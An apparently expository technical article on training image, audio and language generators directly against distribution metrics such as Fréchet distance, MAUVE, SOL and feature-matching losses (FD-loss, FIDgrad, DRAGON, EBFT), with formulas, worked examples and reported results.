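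In the earlier example, the real data has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the generated data has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and FD = 0.5. The derivative of FD is 1 with respect to the generated mean and 1 − 2 = −1 with respect to the generated variance. Raising the variance from 0.25 to 0.26 should therefore lower FD by about 0.01, and FD does fall to 0.490.

A generator produces images, though, and its mean and covariance change only when the images do. In a population of N images, the chain rule gives the derivative for the feature vector z of any one of them:

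$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{FD}}{\partial z}=\frac{2}{N}\bigl(z-T(z)\bigr),\qquad T(z)=\mu_r+B(z-\mu_g)$$

Gradient descent moves z towards T(z), where T is the optimal transport map from the generated Gaussian to the real one, the map that turns one into the other with the least total squared movement. *Dense associative memory for Gaussian distributions* (2025) gives T in the same form. If every feature vector reached its T(z), the generated mean and covariance would equal the real ones, and FD would be zero. *On the Bures-Wasserstein distance between positive definite matrices* (2017) proves this for the covariance. In the example, T(z) = 2z − 1, so a feature at 0.5 moves towards 0, a feature at 0 moves towards −1, and a feature at 1 does not move. If every feature reached its T(z), the cloud would be twice as wide and centred at 0.

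T(z) is a point in feature space that may have no real photograph near it. The push on an image depends on the image's quality only to the extent that its features reflect that quality. Once the mean and covariance match, T(z) = z for every image, so all the pushes vanish. For example, a generator that produced only +1 and −1 would never move towards a bell curve with the same mean and variance.

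The encoder is a differentiable network with fixed parameters, so ordinary backpropagation can translate a desired change in features into a change in pixels, and then into a change in the generator's parameters.

### Why a single batch misleads

The direction T(z) − z depends on the population's mean and covariance, and a batch gives poor estimates of both. With 1,024 images, the feature vectors vary in at most 1,023 of Inception's 2,048 dimensions and have no spread in the rest, even if the generator is perfect.

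Random errors of this kind would average out over thousands of steps, but the estimate also has a bias, which would remain. Suppose there is one feature, the real data are standard normal, and each batch has two samples. A perfect generator has an expected FD of 0.90 instead of zero, because the mean of two samples varies and their standard deviation is usually too small. Among normal generators, the expected FD is lowest, at 0.58, when the standard deviation is only 0.53. Training on such batches would therefore push the generator towards about half the correct spread, because a narrower output makes the batch mean vary less.

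The bias shrinks with larger batches and grows with the number of features. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) finds that the usual estimate has a large bias when the number of samples is far below the square of the number of features. For Inception that square is about 4.2 million, so even the standard 50,000 images are far too few. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) measured the effect of sample size with the generator and image pool fixed. A Fréchet distance was 12.3% higher on 150 images than on 600, and 25.1% higher on 60 than on 600, while the kernel distance KID hardly changed.

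Subtracting a constant doesn't remove the bias, because the bias varies between generators. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019) instead computes FID at several sample sizes and extrapolates to an infinite sample, which works for evaluation but would be awkward at every training step. Bińkowski and colleagues proved that no exact correction exists by considering a generator that draws a fraction α of its images from one distribution and the rest from another. The expected value of any estimate from n images is then a polynomial in α. The true FID contains a square root and is not a polynomial, so the two can't agree for every α.

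### From moment matching to FastFID

MMD can be estimated without bias even from small batches, which may be why researchers trained on kernel distances first. The generative moment matching networks of 2015 used a fixed kernel. MMD GANs later trained the encoder alongside the generator, much as an ordinary GAN trains its discriminator, so the distance the generator was minimising changed during training. In 2017, a variant called McGAN matched the means and covariances of learned features, which is close to using a Fréchet distance.

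FID seemed too slow to use in a training step. In *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance*, Mathiasen and Hvilshøj (2020) timed an evaluation with 10,000 generated images at about 20 seconds, half to run the encoder and half to compute the square root of a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix. With only 128 images, the encoder took a tenth of a second, but the square root took as long as before.

FastFID avoids computing the matrix square root. The FID formula needs only the trace of that root, which is the sum of the square roots of the eigenvalues of Σ_gΣ_r. With 128 images, Σ_g = CCᵀ, where C is a matrix with 2,048 rows and 128 columns. Two matrices multiplied in either order have the same non-zero eigenvalues, so FastFID can replace the 2,048 × 2,048 product CCᵀΣ_r with CᵀΣ_rC, which is only 128 × 128. This cuts a full FID computation from 12.15 seconds to 0.23 without changing the result.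 Over 100,000 training steps, it saves about 13 days.

Mathiasen and Hvilshøj then trained three GANs, each with the usual discriminator loss alone and with FID added, rescaled so that neither term dominated. They repeated each experiment three times and measured FID against validation images. With the extra term, SNGAN finished at an FID of 11.48 instead of 21.81 on CIFAR-10, DCGAN at 11.03 instead of 15.67 on faces, and SAGAN at 97.64 instead of 129.48 on ImageNet.

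When they removed the discriminator from SNGAN after 1,000 steps, the images developed unrealistic artefacts. Images from Glow, a different type of model that they trained on FID and likelihood, developed artefacts too. They guess that a discriminator learns to detect and penalise such artefacts, whereas a fixed encoder can't adapt to them.

They also fine-tuned a trained BigGAN on FID alone, with mixed results. A bird without a beak gained something like a beak, and a dog without a head gained ears, eyes or a head, but some dogs ended up with two heads. If a feature roughly counts heads, the mean term rewards the right average number of heads across all images, regardless of how many each dog has.

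### FD-loss

FastFID used the same 128 images to estimate FD and to compute its gradient. FD-loss, which Yang and colleagues published in April 2026, estimates FD from a much larger population of images but sends gradients only through the current batch.

Before training starts, the software computes the mean and covariance of the real features once. No real images are needed after that. It also generates images with the untrained-on-FD model to fill a queue of features, so that the distance is meaningful from the first step. Each step then goes as follows:

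1. The generator turns 1,024 random inputs into images, in a single pass.
2. The frozen encoder turns the images into features.
3. The new features join the queue, which might hold 50,000, and the oldest 1,024 leave.
4. The software computes FD between the whole queue and the real data.
5. It traces the gradient back through the 1,024 new images, treats all older features as constants, and updates the generator.

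In the formula above, T comes from all 50,000 features, so it is fairly accurate, but only the newest 2% of them move towards it. The older features can't move because the generators that made them no longer exist.

A second version replaces the queue with exponential moving averages. It keeps a running mean μ and a running average M of the products zzᵀ, and updates both with each batch:

$$\mu\leftarrow\beta\mu+(1-\beta)\mu_{\text{batch}},\qquad M\leftarrow\beta M+(1-\beta)M_{\text{batch}},\qquad \Sigma_g=M-\mu\mu^{\top}$$

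With β = 0.999, each new batch counts for 0.1% of the total. The software has to store only one vector and one matrix per encoder, which helps when several encoders contribute to the loss. Yang and colleagues put the encoders' distances on a common scale by dividing each one by its current value, treated as a constant, before adding them up.

To see how much the population size matters, they trained pMF-B, the smallest pixel-MeanFlow generator, on Inception's FD for 50 epochs in each of these settings:

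| Source of the statistics | FID | FDr6 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on FD | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| Current batch only (1,024) | 3.84 | 17.06 |
| Queue of 5,000 | 1.05 | 11.89 |
| Queue of 10,000 | 0.93 | 11.71 |
| Queue of 50,000 | 0.89 | 10.91 |
| Queue of 100,000 | 0.93 | 11.15 |
| Queue of 500,000 | 1.22 | 17.67 |
| Moving average, β = 0.9 | 0.98 | 11.19 |
| Moving average, β = 0.99 | 0.84 | 10.74 |
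| Moving average, β = 0.999 | 0.81 | 10.81 |
| Moving average, β = 0.9999 | 0.98 | 11.63 |

Training on FID made FID worse when the statistics came only from the current batch. A queue of 5,000 samples, about five batches, was enough for most of the improvement.

Different starting points probably explain why the batch-only result seems to contradict FastFID, which improved three GANs with batches of 128. The GANs had FID in their loss while they were still learning to make images, so even a crude estimate probably pointed roughly the right way, and a discriminator was also correcting the images. pMF-B had already finished its ordinary training. At an FID of 3.31 it had much less left to fix, and the errors of a small batch can easily be larger than the generator's own.

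### Too long a queue

The queue of 500,000 is the odd case in the table. Compared with no training on FD, it improved FID from 3.31 to 1.22 but worsened FDr6 from 13.70 to 17.67.

Yang and colleagues blame stale features. A queue of that length holds about 488 batches, so the average feature in it is about 244 updates old, and the loss mostly measures past versions of the generator. If those versions had too little spread in some direction, the loss will keep pushing the current version to spread out after it has reached the right amount, to compensate for the old features that still lower the total spread.

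That explains why the long queue did worse than a short one, but not why FID and FDr6 moved in opposite directions. Among the single-encoder ratios, Inception's fell from 1.98 to 0.72 and DINOv2's from 10.13 to 9.49. ConvNeXt-v2's rose slightly, while MAE's rose from 13.81 to 19.57, CLIP's from 23.30 to 33.92 and SigLIP2's from 31.03 to 40.11. Only Inception was in the loss. The overcorrections probably changed the images in ways that hardly affected Inception's mean and covariance but clearly affected other features, and no term in the loss corrected those changes.

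Age can't be the whole explanation, because the moving average with β = 0.999 had the best FID of all, even though its average age is about 1,000 updates, four times that of the longest queue. The two methods also differ in how they drop old batches. The moving average reduces their weight gradually, while the queue gives a batch from 488 updates ago the same weight as the newest and then discards it. In a simple linear model of training, corrections based on a fading average always settle eventually, but corrections based on a long window with a sharp cutoff can overshoot by more each time. Yang and colleagues did not test whether their generator overshot in this way.

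### Rewards for a set of images

FD-loss requires a gradient from the score to the generator's parameters. Some metrics don't provide one, such as those that count neighbours or collect human votes. Generating text also interrupts the gradient, because text is made of separate words that can't change by a small amount. Diffusion models often take 50 to 250 passes to make an image, and tracing a gradient back through all of them takes a lot of memory.

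Reinforcement learning is one way around this. In a policy-gradient method, the model produces many outputs, a program scores them, and training makes the outputs with above-average scores more likely. The scores can come from any source, but each output needs its own, and FD gives only a single number for the entire set.

In *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) solve this with a subset-replace strategy. They generate a reference set of 5,000 images, balanced across the ImageNet classes. They then replace 50 randomly chosen images with new ones of the same classes and recompute the FID of the full set. Each of the 50 new images gets the negative of this FID as its reward. They repeat this for many subsets, keep the quarter with the highest rewards, and train the model to make the images in those subsets more likely. Every ten steps,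 they regenerate the reference set with the current model.

They applied this to SiT-XL/2, a multi-step image generator. After 450 training steps, FID fell from 8.30 to 5.77. The Fréchet distance computed with DINOv2, which was not used in the reward, fell from 230.39 to 164.88, so the gain extended beyond Inception's features. Both FIDs are for sampling without guidance, a standard technique that strengthens the influence of the requested class. Yang and colleagues measured 2.12 for the same model with guidance.

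For comparison, Li and colleagues trained the model on ImageReward, which predicts how much people will like an individual picture. FID rose to 34.26. A model trained on FID should be expected to have the better FID, so the pictures are stronger evidence than the scores. Under the per-image reward, pictures of the same class came to look alike even when they started from different noise, and many had strange rainbow patterns. With a per-image score, every image can improve by moving towards the same high-scoring picture.

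Reinforcement learning needs random choices to reinforce, so Li and colleagues trained with a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step. Most of the improvement disappeared when they switched to the deterministic sampler, which is normally used because it is faster. They therefore tried a more modest approach on another generator, EDM2, and learned eight weights for averaging eight saved checkpoints. This works with the deterministic sampler, and the images can share one reward because they all depend on the same eight weights. FID fell slightly, from 3.74 to 3.52 for one version of EDM2 and from 2.57 to 2.52 for a larger one.

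### FIDgrad

Erbach and colleagues found a way to give each image its own reward. They ask how FID would change if the generator produced a particular image slightly more often. With the sign reversed, so that higher is better, the answer is

$$r(z)=-2(\mu_g-\mu_r)^{\top}u-u^{\top}(I-B)u+\mathrm{Tr}\bigl[(I-B)\Sigma_g\bigr],\qquad u=z-\mu_g$$

The first term rewards an image for moving the generated mean towards the real one. The second rewards it for adding spread where the generator has too little, or for staying near the centre where it has too much. The third is the same for every image and makes the average reward zero.

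In the running example, where the generated mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, the formula reduces to r = u² − u − 0.25, where u is the image's value minus the generated mean. An image at −0.5 scores 1.75, a typical image at 0.5 scores −0.25, and an image at 1 scores −0.5, the lowest possible score. An image at −3 scores 15.5, although real data are almost never that far out. The formula describes only the effect of a small change, so it rewards an extreme image highly for adding spread. If the generator began to produce many such images, the spread would soon be too large, but the reward would turn negative only after the running statistics reflected the change.

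FIDgrad and FD-loss are closely related. The gradient of the reward r at z is 2(T(z) − z), which is the direction in which FD-loss pushes the same image. FD-loss changes an image to increase its reward, while reinforcement learning makes images that already have a high reward more common.

Erbach and colleagues used the reward where no gradient was available. Their generator, MAR-B, builds an image from 256 patches, normally in random order. They left the generator unchanged and trained a second network, PONDER, to choose the order. For each requested class, they generated eight images from the same noise in different orders, and training favoured the orders that led to above-average rewards. FID fell from 4.09 to 2.78.

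They also computed FDr-5, the average ratio over the five encoders other than Inception, to check whether the network was merely exploiting the reward. FDr-5 improved by only 3%, from 13.69 to 13.28, while FID improved by 32%. The network could also erase patches and fill them in again. With 32 revisions, FID reached 2.70 and FDr-5 reached 12.47. But random order with 32 random revisions had an FDr-5 of 12.82, so most of that improvement came from revising patches, not from learning which ones to revise.

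The formula also shows how noisy the subset-replace reward is. Replacing 50 of 5,000 images changes FID by roughly 1% of the difference between the average FIDgrad scores of the removed and new images. Using the same classes for both sets cancels the effect of an unusual class mix, but each new image's reward still depends on the other 49 new images and the 50 removed ones. If the scores of all 100 vary about equally, an image's own score accounts for about 1% of the variation in its reward. Training can still succeed because helpful kinds of images appear in slightly better subsets on average, but detecting this takes many samples.

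### DRAGON

*DRAGON* (Bai, Casebeer and colleagues, 2025) sorts outputs into a good set and a bad set instead of giving each one a number. The model generates music from text descriptions, and the metric is the Fréchet audio distance (FAD), which is FD with an audio encoder.

At each step, the model generates two batches of clips for the same prompts. The batch with the better FAD becomes the positive set, and the other becomes the negative set. For each prompt in turn, the algorithm swaps the two clips between the sets and keeps the swap only if it improves the positive set's FAD. After one pass, the positive set's FAD is at least as good as that of either original batch. A loss from preference training then makes the positive clips more likely and the negative ones less likely. This procedure works with any score for a set, including measures of diversity.

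The algorithm guarantees nothing about the negative set. Suppose the real data have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, one batch has features +1 and +1, and the other has −1 and −1. Each batch has an FD of 2. Swapping the first pair gives a positive set of one +1 and one −1, with an FD of 0. But the leftover clips that form the negative set are also one +1 and one −1, so it also has an FD of 0, and the loss still trains the model away from it.

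Bai and colleagues agree that the difficulty is assigning credit, because a clip's contribution to a set's score is ambiguous. Their results fit this. With one encoder and one reference collection, training lowered the FAD of the whole set only from 8.26 to 7.58. They also scored each song separately, by cutting it into chunks and comparing the chunks' mean and covariance with those of the reference collection. This per-song score fell from 30.8 to 16.3. The two drops aren't directly comparable, because ordinary training had already brought the model's whole distribution close to the real one, which left the whole-set score less room to improve.

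### Comparing the routes

FD-loss gives the model by far the most information per image. With Inception, it provides a direction with 2,048 components for each image. FIDgrad provides one number per image, subset-replace one number per 50 images, and DRAGON one of two labels. The reward methods therefore need either more samples or fewer decisions to learn, such as the order of patches or eight averaging weights.

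They also require complete sampling runs. Erbach and colleagues' network needed 11.3 million finished images and about 115 hours on four GPUs. The total computation was about 30% of what it took to train MAR-B. Roughly two thirds of it went into producing the images and the network's choices, and almost none went into computing the reward. Li and colleagues' best run took about 20 hours on 16 faster GPUs. When Bai and colleagues trained on a per-clip score, generating the training clips with 10 passes instead of 40 made little difference to the final quality. FD-loss needs only one pass per image and suits generators that work in one pass, but it must store the intermediate results of both the generator and the encoder to compute the gradient.

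FD-loss and FIDgrad reduce small-sample bias with long-running statistics, while Subset-replace and DRAGON compare sets of equal size, so that any bias common to the sets cancels. Random noise remains a problem for these last two methods, and Li and colleagues' own tests suggest there is a lot of it. Their results improved when they enlarged the reference set from 2,500 images to 5,000, became worse at 7,500 than with either smaller set, and recovered at 10,000. There is no obvious reason for 7,500 to be a bad size, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

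The routes also differ in what training can change. PONDER can change only the order in which a frozen generator fills its patches, so it can't add a pattern that the generator would not have produced. FD-loss changes the generator itself and has no such limit.

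## Can a language model be trained to match a distribution of text?

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The draw gives "cat" or "dog" with nothing in between, so the gradient that FD-loss relies on can't pass through it. Naparstek (2026), in *Projected Autoregression*, trained a model to predict a vector first and replace it with the nearest token afterwards, but that replacement is also discrete, so the gradient can't pass through it either.

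Ordinary training with the logarithmic score avoids the problem because it doesn't require the model to generate text. The model predicts each token of a human text from the human tokens before it. Once deployed, however, it continues its own text. If each token had a 1% chance of being one that no human would write there, 63% of 100-token passages would contain at least one such token. The model would then predict every later token from a kind of opening that the training data lack.

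The logarithmic score is strictly proper, so a model that reached its minimum would not make these errors. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues agree in *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (2026), but note that real models always fall short of the minimum and that next-token training does nothing to stop the remaining errors from compounding. They cite Braverman and colleagues (2019), who found that a model's uncertainty about the next token grows as its own text gets longer, whereas with a perfect model it would stay level. This compounding of errors is the main argument for comparing whole generated passages with human ones.

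### How MAUVE compares two sets of texts

The best-known metric for this comparison is MAUVE, which Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) introduced. It works as follows:

1. Collect a set of human texts and a set of generated ones, typically 5,000 generated texts.
2. Run each text through an encoder, by default the language model GPT-2 Large, and keep the vector it computes at the last token.
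3. Pool all the vectors and sort them into k clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points.
4. Count what share of the human texts falls in each cluster, which gives a histogram P, and do the same for the generated texts, which gives Q.
5. Mix the histograms in varying proportions, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, and measure how far each one is from the mixture.
6. Plot the results as a curve and take the area under it.

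For each λ between 0 and 1, the point on the curve is

$$\left(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|R)},\; e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|R)}\right)$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and c is a scaling constant. The first coordinate falls when the model produces text that humans rarely write, and the second when humans write text that the model rarely produces. Pillutla and colleagues call this curve a divergence curve, and it traces the trade-off between the two kinds of error. MAUVE is at most 1, and higher is better.

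If human texts are split equally between two clusters, news and sport, and the model writes only news, the divergence KL(P‖Q) is infinite because the model never produces sport. MAUVE therefore compares each distribution with mixtures of the two. In an equal mixture, three quarters of the texts are news. The divergence from this mixture is 0.288 for the model and 0.144 for the humans, so with the scaling constant c = 1, the point on MAUVE's curve is (0.75, 0.87). If the model wrote half news and half sport, every point would be (1, 1) and the area under the curve would be 1.

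MAUVE agreed with human judgements better than earlier metrics did. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) also found that MAUVE scores fell steadily as GPT-2's passages got longer, while none of three alternative measures did.

The clustering would block gradients even if the tokens didn't. When a text's vector moves slightly within its cluster, the histogram stays the same, so the derivative is zero. When the vector crosses a boundary, the histogram jumps. The clusters also change with each new set of texts. The last two steps are smooth, so a researcher could replace the hard clusters with gradual membership. Another option is to use MAUVE as a reward for a whole set of texts, as DRAGON does with its audio metric. Nobody appears to have published a language model trained on MAUVE in either way. Researchers still use it for evaluation, as in *Empowering Masked Diffusion Models to Self-Correct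 with Leave-One-Out Transformers* (2026).

### Random tokens and unstable scores

MAUVE would be a risky training target anyway. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, took 1,000 human-written passages of about 256 tokens and replaced ten consecutive tokens in each with random ones. They then compared the damaged passages with 1,000 intact ones, using two different encoders:

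| Position of the random tokens | MAUVE with GPT-2 | MAUVE with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.961 | 0.969 |
| Start | 0.949 | 0.037 |
| Middle | 0.898 | 0.100 |
| End | 0.005 | 0.036 |

With GPT-2, MAUVE's default encoder, ten tokens of gibberish at the start of a text lowered the score by 1.3%, while the same gibberish at the end lowered it by 99.4%. MAUVE uses only the vector at the last token, and He and colleagues found that GPT-2 relies mostly on the tokens just before the current one. Training on this version of MAUVE would therefore do very little to shape the opening of a text.

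RoBERTa detects the damage wherever it is, but its scores are hard to train on for another reason. The score is already near zero when random tokens make up only 4% of each passage. *SOL* (Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues, 2026) found the same with a version of MAUVE that averages the vectors of all tokens. Inserting a meaningless token at 10% of positions took the score almost to zero, so it could no longer distinguish moderate damage from severe. A poor model could therefore improve a lot without any visible change in its score.

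Kornhardt and colleagues also kept a model and dataset fixed, varied the number of texts and clusters, and found that MAUVE changed with both. With the usual choice of one cluster for every ten texts, it had not settled even at 5,000 texts. Published values are therefore hard to compare. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026) reports about 0.01 for one diffusion language model, a type of model that starts from masked or noisy text and refines it over several passes. *ELF* (2026) reports 0.83 for another. The second model may well be better, but its evaluation also used a different encoder and a million reference texts instead of 5,000.

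MAUVE seems to succeed partly because it discards detail. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022) attributes most of MAUVE's success to its clusters, which are sensitive to changes in syntax and coherence but not to several kinds of surface change. That may help in ranking good models, but an optimiser could change those surface features with little effect on the score.

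SOL, the metric that Kornhardt and colleagues propose instead, keeps the vectors at every token, so each text becomes a cloud of points. It projects the clouds onto random directions, sorts the projected values, and compares the sorted lists from the two sets of texts, without using clusters. To test SOL on mode collapse, the researchers gradually replaced a set of 3,000 web texts with copies of a single one. SOL rose sharply, as it should, since lower scores are better. In the same test, generative perplexity, a common per-text measure of how predictable a text is to another language model, improved from 14.1 to 8.9.

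SOL's agreement with human rankings of eight text generators is less decisive. For how human-like the texts were, SOL's worst-case rank correlation using GPT-2 Large as the encoder was 0.881, against 0.857 for MAUVE, which is the smallest difference possible with eight items. The gap was wider with Dream, a newer encoder that uses the tokens before and after each position: 0.952 for SOL and 0.881 for MAUVE.

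So far, SOL and Kernel Text Discrepancy are both evaluation tools. Kernel Text Discrepancy, which *Open CDLM* (2026) introduced in November, is an MMD between sets of texts. *Open CDLM* also raises a problem that no choice of metric would solve. Web text contains a lot of poor writing, so a generator that avoids it may please readers more but match the reference set less well.

### Matching the average features of a completion

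*Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does train a language model to match human text in a feature space, called energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT). It compares completions of the same prompt, whereas MAUVE compares whole collections. For a prompt c, let φ(c, y) be the feature vector of the prompt followed by the completion y. The feature-matching loss is

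$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FM}}=\mathbb{E}_{c}\,\bigl\lVert\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim\text{model}}\,\phi(c,\hat y)-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{human}}\,\phi(c,y)\,\bigr\rVert^2$$

This is the first term of the Fréchet distance, the squared difference in means, computed separately for each prompt and then averaged.

The encoder is a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning. Its features are the activations at a quarter, half and three quarters of the network's depth, with the vector from each depth scaled to length 1.

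The human average is usually unknown, because the data contain only one human completion per prompt, much as each weather forecast has only one outcome. Jelassi and colleagues therefore compare the model's average with that single completion:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CFM}}=\mathbb{E}_{c,y}\,\bigl\lVert\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat y}\,\phi(c,\hat y)-\phi(c,y)\,\bigr\rVert^2=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FM}}+\mathbb{E}_c\,\mathrm{Var}\bigl[\phi(c,y)\mid c\bigr]$$

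The extra term is the natural variation among human completions. It doesn't depend on the model, so the two losses have the same gradient.

Suppose a prompt has two good answers, A with features (1, 0) and B with features (0, 1), and humans give each half the time. The average features of the human answers are (0.5, 0.5). A model that always answers A has a feature-matching loss of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Its per-context loss is 0 when the human completion is A and 2 when it is B, which averages to 1. The difference of 0.5 is the variation among the human answers.

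Since gradients can't pass through the tokens, EBFT uses a policy gradient. The model writes n completions of the prompt, and completion j gets the reward

$$r_j=2\,\phi_j\cdot\phi(c,y)-\frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{j'\neq j}\phi_j\cdot\phi_{j'}$$

The reward's alignment term is high when a completion's features resemble those of the human completion. Its diversity term lowers the reward when the completion's features resemble those of the model's other completions.

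Suppose the human completion in the data is A and the model writes four completions, each A or B. The alignment term for A is always 2. If A appears once, it is at right angles to the three Bs, so it loses nothing and its reward is 2. Repeating A lowers the reward for each copy, even though A is the right answer. With two copies, each loses 2/3 and gets 1.33. With three, each gets 0.67, and with four, each gets 0.

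Over many examples, this pushes the model towards the human proportions. If the model answers A with probability p, the expected reward is 1 − 2p for A and 2p − 1 for B. At p = 0.8, A gets −0.6 and B gets 0.6, so training shifts the model towards B until p = 0.5. A reward for correctness alone would give both answers the same score, so it would not restore the balance.

Generating text for every update takes a lot of compute, so EBFT keeps completions short, at eight tokens for code and four for translation. It also takes many prompts from each text by starting completions at regular intervals. A 1,024-token program with a start every eight tokens gives 127 prompts, and the software generates their completions in parallel. Training usually adds the ordinary next-token loss, with a weight γ of up to 0.1.

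### Results on code and translation

Jelassi and colleagues compared EBFT with two standard methods, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). SFT is further next-token training on example answers. In RLVR, the model writes full answers and is rewarded for those that pass an automatic check. The researchers checked code with unit tests and translations with BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation.

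They used Qwen2.5-1.5B for code and Llama3.2-1B for translation. The training sets were 100,000 programming questions with answers, 40,000 samples of raw Python code, and 100,000 pairs of translated sentences. RLVR can't use the raw code because it has no tests. The table gives each method's best results when training began from the original model. Cross-entropy is the average logarithmic score on held-out human text. "Greedy" means the model always chooses its most probable token, and "best of 16" means the best of 16 random attempts is used. The last two columns show the share of programs that pass their tests or, for translation, the score from COMET, a trained quality metric.

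| Task and method | Cross-entropy | Feature-matching loss | Greedy | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding questions: original model | 0.338 | 0.361 | 0.484 | 0.715 |
| SFT | 0.289 | 0.315 | 0.483 | 0.728 |
| RLVR | 0.774 | 0.442 | 0.535 | 0.752 |
| EBFT | 0.207 | 0.258 | 0.548 | 0.771 |
| Raw code: original model | 0.631 | 0.369 | 0.473 | 0.702 |
| SFT | 0.501 | 0.321 | 0.504 | 0.747 |
| EBFT | 0.499 | 0.320 | 0.548 | 0.769 |
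| Translation: original model | 1.870 | 0.637 | 0.644 | 0.745 |
| SFT | 1.782 | 0.690 | 0.717 | 0.795 |
| RLVR | 2.454 | 0.641 | 0.697 | 0.761 |
| EBFT | 1.670 | 0.578 | 0.725 | 0.795 |

The unit tests are the strongest evidence here because their results don't depend on the encoder's features. EBFT matched or slightly beat RLVR on them without using any tests in training. The feature-matching loss is weaker evidence because it uses the same encoder as the training reward, so it should improve with training.

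RLVR improved accuracy on coding questions but more than doubled the cross-entropy. In translation, the RLVR-trained model sometimes produced a reasonable sentence and then added versions labelled as Portuguese or Spanish. RLVR did better when it started from a model that had already been through SFT. It then had the best greedy BLEU score, 0.195 against 0.185 for EBFT from the same start, though BLEU was also its training reward.

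Jelassi and colleagues stress that EBFT achieves lower cross-entropy than SFT, even though SFT is trained to minimise it. But the EBFT runs with the lowest cross-entropy also included it in their loss. With γ = 0, which leaves only feature matching, cross-entropy on coding questions was about 0.25. That is still better than SFT's 0.289, but the improvement is about half as large as in the runs with the lowest cross-entropy.

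It is also unclear whether a closer match to human text explains the gain in accuracy. On raw code, EBFT and SFT are nearly tied on both cross-entropy and feature matching, yet EBFT solves 54.8% of problems with greedy decoding and SFT solves 50.4%. Part of the gain may come from having the model continue its own text during training, even if only for eight tokens.

The gains held for larger versions of Qwen2.5. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, greedy accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.60 at 3 billion parameters and from 0.55 to 0.69 at 7 billion. However, one pass through the coding questions took about 36 hours with EBFT, in code that the researchers had not fully optimised, compared with half an hour with SFT.

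### Rich features and strict propriety

Jelassi and colleagues argue that the feature-matching loss is strictly proper if the features are rich enough for equal averages to imply equal distributions. That is true by definition. They also suggest that their features, with thousands of dimensions, come close to meeting the condition.

Exact strict propriety is impossible with features of that size. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁴⁰ eight-token completions, and specifying a distribution over N completions takes N − 1 numbers. An average feature vector has only a few thousand numbers, too few to specify a distribution over even a single token. Many different distributions must therefore have the same average feature vector.

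This can happen in the example with A and B. Suppose two nonsense answers have features (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, −0.71), which also have length 1. A model that gives the first about 85% of the time and the second about 15% has average features of (0.5, 0.5), the same as the human answers, so its loss is zero even though it never gives a right answer.

A more practical worry is that using a frozen copy of the model as the encoder may fail to detect mistakes the model is likely to make. If the original model represents a subtle bug in almost the same way as correct code, the features will barely distinguish the two. In tests, however, replacing the 1.5-billion-parameter encoder with a 7-billion-parameter one gave similar results, so the smaller encoder's limitations probably weren't what limited the model's performance.

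More surprisingly, an encoder with random weights did only modestly worse. This suggests that much of the benefit doesn't depend on what the encoder has learned about code. That may be partly because all the main runs "whiten" the features when computing the reward, rescaling them for each prompt so that no direction dominates. With only four completions and thousands of dimensions, whitening puts any completions with different features at right angles to one another, however similar they were before. "x += 1" and "x = x + 1" then count as no more alike than two unrelated lines. The diversity term therefore penalises only exact repeats, by 1.33 for a completion that appears twice and 2 for one that appears four times.

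Jelassi and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that training on the whitened reward doesn't minimise any particular loss, because it leaves out how the rescaling depends on the model. The argument about strict propriety therefore doesn't cover the reward they used. In theory, adding the next-token loss makes the combined objective strictly proper for any positive γ, but that guarantee comes entirely from the logarithmic score, which language models already train on.

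The diversity term still matters in practice. When the researchers weakened or removed it and also set γ to zero, cross-entropy rose during training.

A kernel distance would close part of the theoretical gap. Kornhardt and colleagues cite a proof that a transformer, the usual kind of language model, almost always gives different texts different vectors. A characteristic kernel on those vectors could then distinguish any two distributions of text, given unlimited samples. *Representation-Space MMD for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) trains on a distance of this kind, with a Gaussian kernel and a single human text for each estimate. One is enough because the similarity among human texts, like the human variation in EBFT, doesn't depend on the model. For models that produce discrete tokens, the method draws several batches of text from the same predictions and uses a policy gradient to favour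 batches with a lower distance.

This work applies a similar idea to another kind of model, so it doesn't test EBFT. No independent test of EBFT appears to have been published.

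## Can diversity and mode coverage be trained directly?

The diversity term in feature matching pushes a model's completions apart only until they vary as human ones do. Other groups have made diversity itself an objective, because reinforcement learning tends to reduce it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, measured this loss in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. When they sampled several answers to the same open-ended prompt, an average of 5.28 were distinct before reinforcement learning on a quality score alone, and only 2.08 were distinct afterwards.

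Some diversity measures, such as recall and coverage, use reference data, whereas others, such as the Vendi score and average pairwise distance, use only the model's outputs. Measures that use only outputs are convenient for open-ended questions, which rarely come with a reference set of good answers, but they don't indicate how much variety would be right.

### The Vendi score and pairwise distance

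Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed an idea from ecology, where diversity can mean the effective number of species in a habitat. They start from a similarity function that equals 1 for identical items and 0 for unrelated ones, and put the similarities between all pairs of n samples into a matrix K. If λ₁ to λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, the score is

$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Bigr)$$

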